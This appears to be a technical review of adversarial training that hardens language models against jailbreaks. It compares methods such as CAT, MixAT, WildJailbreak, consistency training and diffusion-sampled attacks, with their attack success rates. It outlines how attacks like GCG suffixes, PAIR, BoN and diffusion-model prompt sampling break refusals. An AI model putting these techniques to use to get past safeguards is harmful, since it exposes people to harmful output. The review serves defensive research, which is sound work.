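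$$\text{error under attack}\;\le\; O(d)+O\!\Big(\frac{d^2}{N}\Big)+O\!\Big(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\Big)$$

where d is the number of values in each example and O(·) leaves out constant factors. Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths. Doubling the training length makes its denominator 16 times larger, so the attacker's suffix can become four times longer before the term returns to its old size. The training length therefore only has to grow with the square root of the length used in the attack.

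The proof assumes that training runs for an unlimited time from a special starting point, on an upper bound of the real loss because the real one is too hard to analyse. It also assumes that the suffixes are not much longer than the rest of the prompt, and that the attacker wants any wrong prediction, whereas a jailbreaker wants a particular kind of answer. Since the constants are unknown, a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many tokens are enough.

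Fu and colleagues trained five open models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every case. The success rate of GCG attacks correlated strongly (above 0.7) on all five models with the ratio √M_test / M_train, where M_test is the length of the attack suffix and M_train the length of the training suffix. This fits the theorem but doesn't establish the square root, because any formula that rises with M_test and falls with M_train would probably correlate as well. With BEAST and GCQ, two suffix searches not used in training, the correlation was significant on only some of the models.

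### Why perturbed embeddings might protect against text

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* applies a similar analysis to embedding perturbations. It gives the simple transformer an embedding matrix, perturbs the embeddings in training, and then lets the attacker change the original inputs. The error under attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

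Here ε is the size of the perturbations in training, ρ is the size of the attacker's changes, and the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε lowers the bound, so training on perturbed embeddings can protect against changes to the input itself.

The bound shows that larger perturbations can make the model more robust, but not that the model stays useful. The singular values are those of the trained matrix, which may itself change with ε. If the matrix stays fixed, the formula for the trained model's prediction shrinks toward zero as ε grows. A model that always predicts zero cannot be manipulated, but it is also useless, like a chatbot that refuses everything.

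The analysis also suggests that singular values should be neither very large nor very small. A method called ER-CAT therefore penalizes their variance by adding a term to CAT's loss. In tests on six models, ER-CAT made Llama 2 more robust than CAT did to all six attacks. It made Vicuna less robust to all six but kept it much more useful. ER-CAT also put less weight on the adversarial part of the loss (0.1 instead of 0.5), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Changing the strength of the penalty made little difference.

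### More weight for harder examples

Most of these methods average the loss over all attacked requests, so a few very successful attacks can get lost among many easy ones. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose WARDEN, which leaves the attacks as they are and changes the average. It minimises the worst average loss that any reweighting of the examples could produce, provided the new weights stay within a set distance of equal weights. The central part of the resulting loss, for n examples with losses Lᵢ, is

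$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/\tau}\Big),\qquad\text{which gives example } i \text{ the weight}\quad w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}$$

If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, their weights at τ = 10 are 45% and 55%, close to an ordinary average. At τ = 2 they are 27% and 73%. The version that usually worked best with CAPO recalculates τ at every step from the current losses.

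WARDEN helped most where many attacks still succeeded after the original training method. Adding it to CAPO on Mistral-7B reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Zephyr-7B, the rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model then answered fewer than half of a set of harmless questions. Adding WARDEN to MixAT on Llama 3 8B reduced the GCG attack's successes from five of 40 requests (12.5%) to two (5%).

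Zhang and colleagues tested direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. They didn't test PAP, PAIR or TAP, so their results provide little evidence about attacks that rewrite the request, which were CAT's main weakness on Zephyr-7B. They acknowledge that giving more weight to hard training examples doesn't guarantee protection against very different attacks.

### Where the protection stops

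Training on one class of attack often gives some protection against another, but more of the same training doesn't necessarily add to it. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, PAIR, an attack that doesn't use a suffix, succeeded 84% of the time on the original Vicuna and 53% of the time after training on five-token suffixes. With longer training suffixes, the rate stayed between 42% and 55%. On Qwen 2.5, PAIR's success rate fell from 71% to 20% with five-token suffixes and was 26% with fifty-token ones. The success rate of DeepInception, which also doesn't use a suffix, fell to 0% on both models once the training suffixes reached 20 tokens.

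R2D2's low PAIR score on Zephyr-7B is especially doubtful. *MixAT* reports 7.5%, while Xhonneux and colleagues give 40% in their text and 60% in their chart. *MixAT* also reports that on harmful requests from XSTest instead of HarmBench, PAIR broke R2D2 87.5% of the time and TAP 62.5%, while neither attack broke the MixAT model. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that R2D2 does better on HarmBench because the requests there are phrased as commands, which R2D2 had partly learned to refuse. It often answered the same harmful requests when they were phrased as polite questions.

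Attacking R2D2 directly may also overstate its robustness. TAP prompts developed on the undefended Zephyr-7B broke R2D2 on ten of 40 requests, while TAP run on R2D2 itself broke it on six. PAIR prompts developed on the CAT model broke R2D2 on eight requests, while PAIR run on R2D2 itself broke it on three. This resembles one of the warning signs for gradient masking, although PAIR and TAP don't use gradients. R2D2 learns to give one fixed refusal, which may leave the attacker model with little to learn from each failed attempt. The numbers are small, however, and random variation between runs could account for some of the difference.

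Yu and colleagues found that some GCG suffixes still worked against models trained with ReFAT because they pushed the model into answering in another language or in very informal English. The team had calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English requests, and they suggest using more varied ones.

Attacking the model during its own training is good at finding weaknesses specific to that model, which a fixed set of attacks from other models may miss. But each method finds only some kinds of attack. A suffix search doesn't produce a persuasive argument, and a small embedding perturbation stays near the original wording. MixAT covered more kinds of attack because it started from prompts that another model had reworded, although training on the reworded prompts alone left a worst-case attack success rate of 77.5%. Borrowed attacks are therefore most useful to a developer who already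 attacks the model directly when they are of a kind that the direct search would not find.

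## Training on a fixed stock of attacks made elsewhere

The version of Zephyr-7B trained only on reworded requests is a close language-model counterpart to ensemble adversarial training, because another model wrote the training attacks and they did not change as Zephyr-7B learned to resist them. Its results are therefore evidence about the argument's second premise, that a model which resists a fixed set of attacks made elsewhere will also resist most of the attacks someone could find against it.

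How well such a model resists new attacks depends on how they differ from the ones it was trained on. An attacker can apply a method from the training data to a harmful request that isn't in it, develop the attack on a source model that wasn't used to produce the training data, or use a different method. Robustness to one of these kinds of attack doesn't imply robustness to another, and "unseen attacks" in a paper can mean any of them.

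### Rewordings from another model

*MixAT* calls this baseline PAP-AT. It trains the model to refuse PAP's rewordings of harmful requests. A language model writes these rewordings without using a target's replies, so PAP needs no surrogate model. The image attacks of 2017 were computed on surrogate models rather than written by a model. The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after PAP-AT, on 40 requests from HarmBench.

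| Model | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 87.5 → 2.5 | 85.0 → 5.0 | 97.5 → 15.0 | 85.0 → 55.0 | 100.0 → 57.5 | 100.0 → 77.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.5 → 10.0 | 90.0 → 50.0 | 95.0 → 65.0 | 80.0 → 50.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.0 → 2.5 | 47.5 → 15.0 | 67.5 → 22.5 | 47.5 → 52.5 | 82.5 → 40.0 | 90.0 → 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 5.0 | 55.0 → 12.5 | 77.5 → 22.5 | 57.5 → 55.0 | 100.0 → 35.0 | 100.0 → 67.5 |
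| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.5 → 10.0 | 75.0 → 27.5 | 82.5 → 50.0 | 70.0 → 67.5 | 100.0 → 2.5 | 100.0 → 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.0 → 35.0 | 87.5 → 80.0 | 97.5 → 92.5 | 70.0 → 80.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |

On most of the models, training on PAP also protected considerably against TAP and PAIR, which were not in the training data. Training on a fixed stock of attacks can therefore protect against some attacks that adjust to the target's replies.

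The training did much less against GCG. On four of the six models, GCG's success changed by at most four requests out of 40 (10 percentage points) in either direction. On the other two, Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, it fell by 30 points. Before the training, those two models answered at least 80% of the harmful requests without any attack, while the other four answered 30% or fewer. So the drop may only show that Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B learned to refuse harmful requests at all, which ordinary refusal training might also have achieved.

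The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, learned very little. PAP itself still succeeded 35% of the time, and AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% to 55%. The model could be trained to resist attacks, since the full MixAT method cut its worst-case attack success rate to 7.5% in the same number of training steps.

After PAP-AT, Zephyr-7B still answered 17.5% of plain harmful requests, compared with 2.5% under the PAP attack. PAP-AT trains on no plain harmful requests, and *MixAT* suggests that training on too few of them can cause this weakness.

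A separate test compared attacks developed on the trained model with attacks borrowed from another model. GCG suffixes developed on the undefended Zephyr-7B got the PAP-trained version to answer 20% of requests, fewer than the 25% it answered with no attack. Suffixes developed on the PAP-trained version itself got it to answer 47.5%. PAIR got it to answer 5% with borrowed prompts and 32.5% when run on it directly. Testing only with borrowed attacks would have made this model look far safer than it was, which is strong evidence against the second premise.

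### Frozen and renewed perturbations

A developer can keep the borrowed rewordings and add attacks on the model being trained. In one version of MixAT, every harmful training request was a PAP rewording, as in PAP-AT, with an added embedding perturbation computed on the model being trained. On Zephyr-7B, adding the perturbations lowered the worst-case success rate from 77.5% to 12.5%. GCG's success rate fell from 55% to 2.5%, and the rate for human-written jailbreaks fell from 57.5% to 10%. The comparison covers only one model, but the worst-case difference of 26 requests out of 40 is far too large to be chance.

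The *MixAT* team also tested whether the perturbations have to keep up with the model. In a static version of the method, they generated all the training attacks on the base model, before it had learned anything from the training. PAP ignores the target's replies, so freezing made no real difference to how the rewordings came about. It did change the perturbations. If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, θ for the current weights, x′ for the request or its rewording, and ŷ for the harmful answer, the two versions look for

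$$\delta_{\text{renewed}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\log p_{\theta}(\hat y\mid x'+\delta),\qquad \delta_{\text{frozen}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\log p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x'+\delta)$$

The resulting attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Attack | Zephyr-7B, renewed | Zephyr-7B, frozen | Llama 3 8B, renewed | Llama 3 8B, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
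| PAP | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| TAP | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| PAIR | 0.0 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 30.0 |
| GCG | 12.5 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 40.0 |
| Human-written | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Worst case | 15.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 55.0 |

The paper's text gives worst-case figures of 12.5% instead of 15% for Zephyr-7B with renewed perturbations, and 52.5% instead of 55% for Llama 3 8B with frozen ones, a difference of one request in each case. On Zephyr-7B, the rise in the worst case could be chance, but PAIR's rise from zero to eight successes probably isn't. On Llama 3 8B, the difference is large enough to take seriously, but part of it may reflect general caution, since the version with renewed perturbations answered only 40% of XSTest's harmless prompts and the frozen version answered 56%.

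Frozen perturbations would do worse because the perturbation that most harms the base model stops being the most harmful one as the weights change. The loss on it can become small while other perturbations still work. Image classifiers had the same problem, but freezing also helped them by stopping the network from making its own single-step attacks harmless. MixAT's perturbations take ten steps and are probably harder for a model to make harmless in that way, so there is less to gain from freezing them.

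All the frozen perturbations came from an earlier state of the same model, about as similar a surrogate as one could find, so the experiment doesn't test attacks from other models. The result is good evidence that attacks on a model's internal numbers become less useful for training as the model changes, but weaker evidence about frozen text attacks. The frozen version was still more robust than PAP-AT, with a worst-case attack success rate of 25% against 77.5% on Zephyr-7B and 55% against 70% on Llama 3 8B. Some of that advantage may come from the plain harmful requests in its training data.

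### Collections of written attacks

Developers can also build a large collection of text attacks once and train on it. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) filled a grid with attacks, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. A language model takes a prompt from one cell and rewrites it to suit another. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the second cell. The prompt that drew the more harmful answer stays in the cell. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts worked on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

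These attacks are fixed once the search ends, but the search selected them using the target model's own answers, so they are not borrowed. Samvelyan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on such data made models more resistant to unseen attacks and to further rounds of the same search. A further round is a fairly demanding test because the search adjusts to the retrained model, but it uses the same attack method that produced the training data.

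*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) took its jailbreak tactics from ordinary users. The team collected about 16,850 prompts from public chatbot logs, keeping only those that drew a harmful answer from Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training. GPT-4 identified about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics in these prompts, and these fell into about 5,700 groups. GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model, then wrote new attacks by applying two to seven tactics to each harmful request. Classifiers removed attacks that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful purpose. Nobody tested the attacks on a target model before adding them to the dataset, so apart from the early filter with Tulu2-7B, they weren't aimed at any particular model.

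The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with answers. About 83,000 of the prompts are attacks, and another 79,000 are harmless requests written in the same style. The rest are plain requests, half of them harmful. The team fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions plus different parts of this dataset. They tested each model on new WildJailbreak attacks and on DAN, a collection of jailbreak templates written by people. Attack success rates are in percent.

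| Safety data added | New WildJailbreak attacks | DAN templates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 66.0 |
| Plain requests only, harmful and harmless | 57.5 | 43.7 |
| Attacks only | 1.0 | 44.3 |
| Attacks and harmless look-alikes | 2.5 | 16.0 |
| All four kinds | 1.7 | 14.0 |

The model trained on attacks alone refused almost all new attacks from the same source. Yet it did no better on DAN than a model trained on no attacks, so a test on held-out examples would have greatly overstated its robustness. Adding the harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced DAN's success rate by 28 points. A likely explanation is that a model trained on attacks alone can succeed by refusing anything written in the style of WildJailbreak, and this one did refuse 54.8% of the harmless look-alikes. Once the data includes harmless requests in the same style, the model has to base its refusals on what the user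 is asking for.

The DAN templates and the tactics behind WildJailbreak both came from chatbot users, so they probably overlap, and it is unclear how new the templates were. Training directly on such templates isn't obviously better, though. DAN templates still succeeded 27.3% of the time after training on an older mixture of public safety data that included DAN prompts.

Adding 2,000 safety examples significantly improved the model, but the team needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary instructions, before it responded properly to more than 95% of harmful and harmless test prompts.

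### Consistency training

A training example needs an answer as well as an attack. In consistency training, the answer comes from the model itself, which learns to respond to a request altered by an attack as it would to the original. The developer doesn't have to write refusals, but the method works only if the model already refuses the original request.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied several standard attacks, including role play and added text, to HarmBench requests. It kept an example only if the model being trained refused the plain request and answered the attacked one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. This filter made the training data specific to each model, although the attack techniques were generic. The paper's main method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), uses the model's refusals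 of the plain requests as fixed target answers for the attacked ones.

BCT cut the attack success rate on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm and from 47.2% to 8.4% on WildguardTest, two sets of new requests. On Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, attacks still succeeded 33.7% of the time on ClearHarm, down from 88.8%. The tests mixed jailbreaks from the training data with unfamiliar ones, and the results aren't reported separately, so they show that the protection extended to new requests but not how far it extended to new jailbreak methods.

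Irpan and colleagues also tried refusals from an older model as the target answers. On Gemma 3 4B, these worked much better than the model's own refusals, with an attack success rate of 3.9% on ClearHarm. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, they worked worse, with a rate of 11.2%. It is therefore unclear whether the source of the answers matters much when they are fixed in advance.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, kept the attacks fixed but renewed the answers. In on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the current model writes its own answer y to the attacked request x̂ at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each token of that answer as if it were a reply to the plain request x. Training lowers the average of

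$$d_t=\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\hat x)-\log p_0(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where p₀ is the frozen copy and y_{<t} is the answer up to token t. Suppose the current model begins its answer with "Sure", to which it gives a probability of 0.6, while the frozen copy gives "Sure" only 0.001. Then d is about 6.4, and training pushes that opening down strongly. If the answer begins with "Sorry" instead, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, d is about −1.1 and training makes that opening more likely. The model gets corrections on the mistakes it currently makes, whereas BCT shows it the same stored refusals throughout.

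Han and colleagues took most of their attacks from a public collection of PAIR prompts in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). Those prompts had been used to attack GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, but Han and colleagues don't say which of these targets theirs came from. Some of the prompts failed on the models they wanted to train, so they had another model, Qwen2.5-7B, write replacements against the untrained versions of those models until more than 90% of the 100 training requests had an attack that worked. The final stock had one attack per request, each a role-play or scenario prompt in the style of PAIR.

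They tested the trained models on 100 other HarmBench requests, first with fixed PAIR prompts and then with an attacker model trained separately against each defended model. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Fixed: no defence | Fixed: BCT | Fixed: OPCT | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: BCT | Adaptive: OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
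| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

BCT and OPCT look equally good against the fixed attacks, but those prompts were too weak to reveal a difference, breaking the undefended models only about a third of the time. Against the adaptive attacker, the two methods differed clearly on both Qwen models. BCT's 0% on gpt-oss-20b means little because that training had reduced the model's accuracy on three general benchmarks to single digits.

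This is the best result for a fixed stock of attacks. After training on only 100 attacks, the models resisted almost everything a newly optimised attacker produced. This suggests that renewing the model's answers during training may matter more than renewing the attacks, at least while the attacker uses the same general method. But OPCT also involved more training. On Qwen3-4B it went through the prompts 18 times and sampled eight answers to each, while BCT went through them five times with one stored answer to each, so part of the gain may come from the extra training. The adaptive attacker still wrote PAIR-style prompts, and the study didn't test suffix or cipher attacks, so it doesn't show whether OPCT shares PAP-AT's weakness to GCG.

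### New requests, new methods and new source models

Protection carries over well to new requests. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, directly on HarmBench and then tested them on requests very unlikely to have been in their training data. The attack success rate fell by 26.1% on the new requests, almost as much as on HarmBench itself (27.9%). On harmful requests from XSTest, TAP succeeded 80% of the time against the undefended Zephyr-7B but never against the PAP-trained version, and PAIR's success rate fell from 90% to 2.5%. WildJailbreak and both consistency-training studies show similar generalisation.

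New attack methods are harder to defend against, and the outcome depends on how closely they resemble the ones used in training. PAP-AT protected against other rewriting attacks but gave little protection against suffixes. Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that training on GCG suffixes cut the success rates of two other suffix attacks, AmpleGCG and a version of AutoDAN that differs from the one in *MixAT*, to nearly zero in most cases. But they warn that training on a single attack may not generalise to unseen ones, and suggest using several.

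Peng and colleagues measured this drop-off in a filter that screens prompts, not in a model's own refusals. They trained the filter on one example of each of six attack strategies, plus many imitations written by a language model. The success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. For modified versions of the strategies, with changes such as misspellings or a different code, it still fell by a factor of more than 15. An entirely new strategy would presumably succeed more often than these variants of known attacks.

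There is much less evidence about attacks from new source models. PAP rewordings and WildJailbreak attacks have no source model in the relevant sense, and OPCT's test attacker worked on the defended model directly. In *MixAT*'s tests, attacks developed on other versions of Zephyr-7B rarely broke the PAP-trained version, but those developed on hardened versions were weak even against the undefended model. The most successful attacks were GCG suffixes developed on a MixAT-trained Zephyr-7B, which got PAP-trained versions of both Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B to answer 30% of requests. Suffixes from the undefended Zephyr-7B got them to answer 20% and 15%, respectively. The tests used only 40 requests, so this is only weak evidence that attacks developed on hardened models work better against hardened targets.

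The same pattern is much clearer in images. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained classifiers block attacks made on ordinary networks but are surprisingly vulnerable to attacks made on other adversarially trained networks. If language models behave similarly, a stock of attacks from undefended public models would leave out an important source of attacks, namely adversarially trained models.

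No published experiment on language-model refusals appears to vary the number of surrogates while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Such an experiment could train one copy of a model on 1,000 attacks from a single surrogate and another on 100 attacks from each of ten, using the same attack methods and requests. Testing both on attacks from an eleventh model would show whether more sources help. The nearest equivalent concerns deepfake detectors, which classify images as real or generated. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports that training on attacks from several surrogates and several methods helped detectors resist unseen and transferred attacks. For image classifiers, though, Sitawarin and colleagues found that the choice of source models mattered far more than their number. Nobody seems to have checked which matters for refusals.

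## Sampling attacks from a diffusion language model

A developer can get varied attacks from a single model, rather than many surrogates, if that model can write many different prompts that all tend to draw the same harmful answer. In February 2026, Hu and colleagues published Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), a method that trains on prompts from such a generator. It is a good test of the third premise, that training on a varied set of attacks protects against attacks outside the set.

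### From an answer back to its prompts

Most language models generate text from left to right, so they can continue a prompt with an answer but can't directly work back from an answer to the prompts that might have led to it. A diffusion language model learns to fill gaps anywhere in a text. It starts with some or all of the tokens hidden and fills them in over several rounds, using whatever is visible on either side. If someone supplies an answer and hides the prompt, the model fills in a plausible prompt, usually a different one on each run.

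In terms of probability, an ordinary model learns p(y | x), the probability of answer y after prompt x. A diffusion model learns the joint probability p(x, y), which also gives the reverse:

$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(y)}$$

Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, used this as an attack. Because language models learn from overlapping text, they expect prompts that the generator finds plausible for a harmful answer to work on models it has never met. If a share α of these prompts breaks the target, the chance that at least one of N prompts succeeds is

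$$1-(1-\alpha)^N$$

If each prompt independently has an α = 0.2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of N = 1,000 prompts succeeds is about 86%. The attack can therefore score very highly in a test that allows a thousand tries, even if nearly every prompt fails.

Lüdke and colleagues sampled 2,000 prompts per request without any access to the target. At least one prompt worked for 98% of requests on a version of Llama 3 8B hardened with LAT, and for 88% on a version hardened with MixAT. When an ordinary uncensored model reworded each request 2,000 times instead, the rates were only 59% and 20%. Starting from the answer evidently finds prompts that rewording the request misses. The prompts also transferred to OpenAI's GPT-5, where 100 tries per request succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits.

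### The training objective

Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and sampled 1,000 prompts for each from an openly available diffusion model. They ran these on the model they wanted to harden, had a judge model score the answers, and kept the 16 most effective prompts per request, which gave them a fixed set of 1,600. Elsewhere they describe a slightly different criterion, keeping prompts that make the intended harmful answer likely. Another model wrote the prompts, but the researchers selected them using the target model's own answers, so they are not purely borrowed attacks.

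During training, each prompt also gets an embedding perturbation, which the procedure computes on the current model as in CAT. The full objective is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DAT}}=\mathbb E_{\hat y\sim\mathcal D_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid\hat y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_s\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}$$

where ŷ is a harmful answer from the collection 𝒟_harm, p_diff is the generator, and y_s is a refusal. The last term penalises drift from the original model on ordinary prompts, and λ sets its weight.

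A model may be vulnerable because its training prompts cover too little of what people could write, or because the attack around each training prompt was too weak. The average in this formula, taken over samples from the generator, is meant to fix the first problem, and the maximum, taken over the perturbation δ, the second. Xhonneux and colleagues had limited the size of δ, but Hu and colleagues removed the limit and restricted only the number of attack steps.

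### What the bound covers

Hu and colleagues justify the generator with a theorem. Let R_nat be the model's average loss over the natural prompts that go with harmful answers in human language, and R_diff its average loss over the generator's prompts. Both use the loss under the worst perturbation. If that loss always lies between −M and M, then

$$\big|R_{\text{nat}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2M\varepsilon,\qquad\text{provided that}\quad \mathbb E_{\hat y}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid\hat y),\,p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid\hat y)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

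The condition on the right is the fidelity assumption, where q(· | ŷ) is the true distribution of prompts for the answer ŷ. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

If a quantity stays between −M and M, its averages under two distributions can differ by at most 2M times their total variation distance. Applying this to each harmful answer and averaging over the answers proves the bound. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two average losses differ by at most 0.2. With ε = 0.9, the bound is 1.8, which is almost no constraint because two losses between −1 and 1 can never differ by more than 2.

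Nobody can measure ε, because nobody knows q. Lüdke and colleagues offer some indirect evidence by comparing three generators trained on 580 billion, 2.3 trillion and 20 trillion tokens of text. The generators' prompts broke the MixAT model on 5%, 80% and 88% of requests, respectively. This fits the idea that more training brings a generator closer to natural language, although the weakest generator, unlike the other two, also started as an ordinary left-to-right model.

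The theorem behind ensemble adversarial training similarly bounds the loss on future attacks by the loss on the training attacks plus a distance. That distance depends on the future attacker, who must not be much stronger than the training attackers. DAT's bound leaves out the attacker and instead assumes that future prompts follow the distribution of natural language. GCG suffixes violate this assumption because people almost never write such strings.

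Rare natural prompts are also a problem. If a style of request makes up 0.1% of the natural prompts, a model could fail on every one of them and its average loss would rise by at most 0.002M, but an attacker could use only that style. The WARDEN method of Zhang and colleagues would give such failures more weight, but only if the training set already contains prompts in that style.

The training also departs from the theorem in several ways. The bound compares averages over unlimited samples, whereas the model trains on 16 prompts for each of 100 requests. The ensemble theorem does include terms for this sampling error. Filtering also changes the distribution, since the best 16 prompts out of 1,000 are not typical of what the generator writes. The logarithms in the loss are also unbounded. Hu and colleagues note that clipping the loss would bound them, but they removed CAT's cut-offs because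 that improved robustness. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the method, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

### Results on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B

Hu and colleagues tested their models on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on Llama 3 8B. "Repeated request" means sampling 1,000 answers to the plain request, and the diffusion attack uses 1,024 prompts per request.

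| Training | GCG | PAIR | BoN | Repeated request | Diffusion attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

The version trained on diffusion prompts without perturbations is the closest to ensemble adversarial training, because it learned from a fixed set of attacks that another model wrote. It resisted new diffusion prompts well, and it resisted PAIR as well as the CAT version did. GCG's success rate fell by about half. But BoN, which scrambles words and alters capitalization, still succeeded 88% of the time. The generator writes fluent text, so the training data probably contained almost nothing like these edits.

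CAT, by contrast, stopped BoN completely but did little against diffusion prompts. Each half of DAT leaves a worst-case rate of 88% on its own, and combining them lowers it to 36%. The perturbations helped against BoN and, to a smaller extent, GCG, but not against the diffusion attack itself. The rate for that attack was 32% with them and 23% without, a difference that could be chance with 100 requests. DAT, CAT and MixAT all answered about 46% of XSTest's harmless prompts on this model, so general caution doesn't explain DAT's advantage over the other two.

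On Qwen2.5-14B, the worst-case rate was 18% for DAT, 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT. For this model, DAT's perturbations took 40 attack steps and CAT's only 20, so some of the improvement may come from stronger attacks instead of better coverage.

Hu and colleagues attribute MixAT's failure against diffusion prompts to training on attacks specific to one model, such as GCG suffixes. But half of MixAT's training batches start from PAP's fluent rewordings, which aren't specific to any model. A more likely explanation is that PAP's persuasion strategies cover only a small part of what people can write. If so, training prompts need to be varied in kind as well as natural.

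### How many prompts, and which ones

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of diffusion prompts per request. The diffusion attack succeeded 54% of the time with one prompt and 22% with 16. The main results give 32% for what they describe as the same setting, so a difference of ten points between versions may not mean much. The fall from 54% is larger and supports the claim that more samples give better coverage, at least of the generator's own output.

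The choice of prompts mattered even more. After training on the 16 most effective prompts per request, the diffusion attack failed on 78% of requests. After training on the 16 least effective, it failed on only 39%, less than the 46% achieved with a single effective prompt.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the training prompts must be data-specific, meaning likely to draw harmful answers in human language generally. The experiment doesn't quite establish this. The filter measures how well a prompt works on the model being hardened, and a prompt could score well by exploiting a quirk of that model. Filtering with a different model would distinguish between these explanations. If prompts chosen on one model hardened another equally well, developers could share them without filtering again for each model.

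### How new was the strongest test attack?

DAT's large lead comes from one attack, the same diffusion method that produced its training data. The test used new harmful requests, but Hu and colleagues list only one diffusion model, so the training and test prompts apparently came from the same generator. CAT, LAT and MixAT, unlike DAT, had not been trained on attacks produced by this method.

A fairer comparison leaves the diffusion attack out. The paper doesn't give a worst-case rate for the other four attacks together, but the individual rates set limits on it. It can't be lower than the highest of the four or higher than their sum. These are the resulting ranges, in percent:

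| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | 13–17 | 14–34 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4–10 | 5–7 |
| DAT | 8–18 | 5–8 |

On Llama 3 8B, DAT was about level with CAT, and on Qwen2.5-14B it did better than CAT but no better than MixAT. Training on samples from the generator protected models well against that generator's attacks but gave little clear advantage against others. This is still useful because the diffusion attack takes little compute and broke every other defence. However, it only weakly supports the premise, which concerns attackers not anticipated in training.

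DAT did much worse in a later test. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) attacked the released DAT models on the same 100 requests with its own version of PAIR. This version was far stronger, breaking the undefended Qwen2.5-14B on 92% of requests, compared with the 45% Hu and colleagues had measured. Against DAT, it succeeded 38% of the time on Llama 3 8B and 35% on Qwen2.5-14B, up from 8% and 0%. The worst-case rates rose to 47% and 44%.

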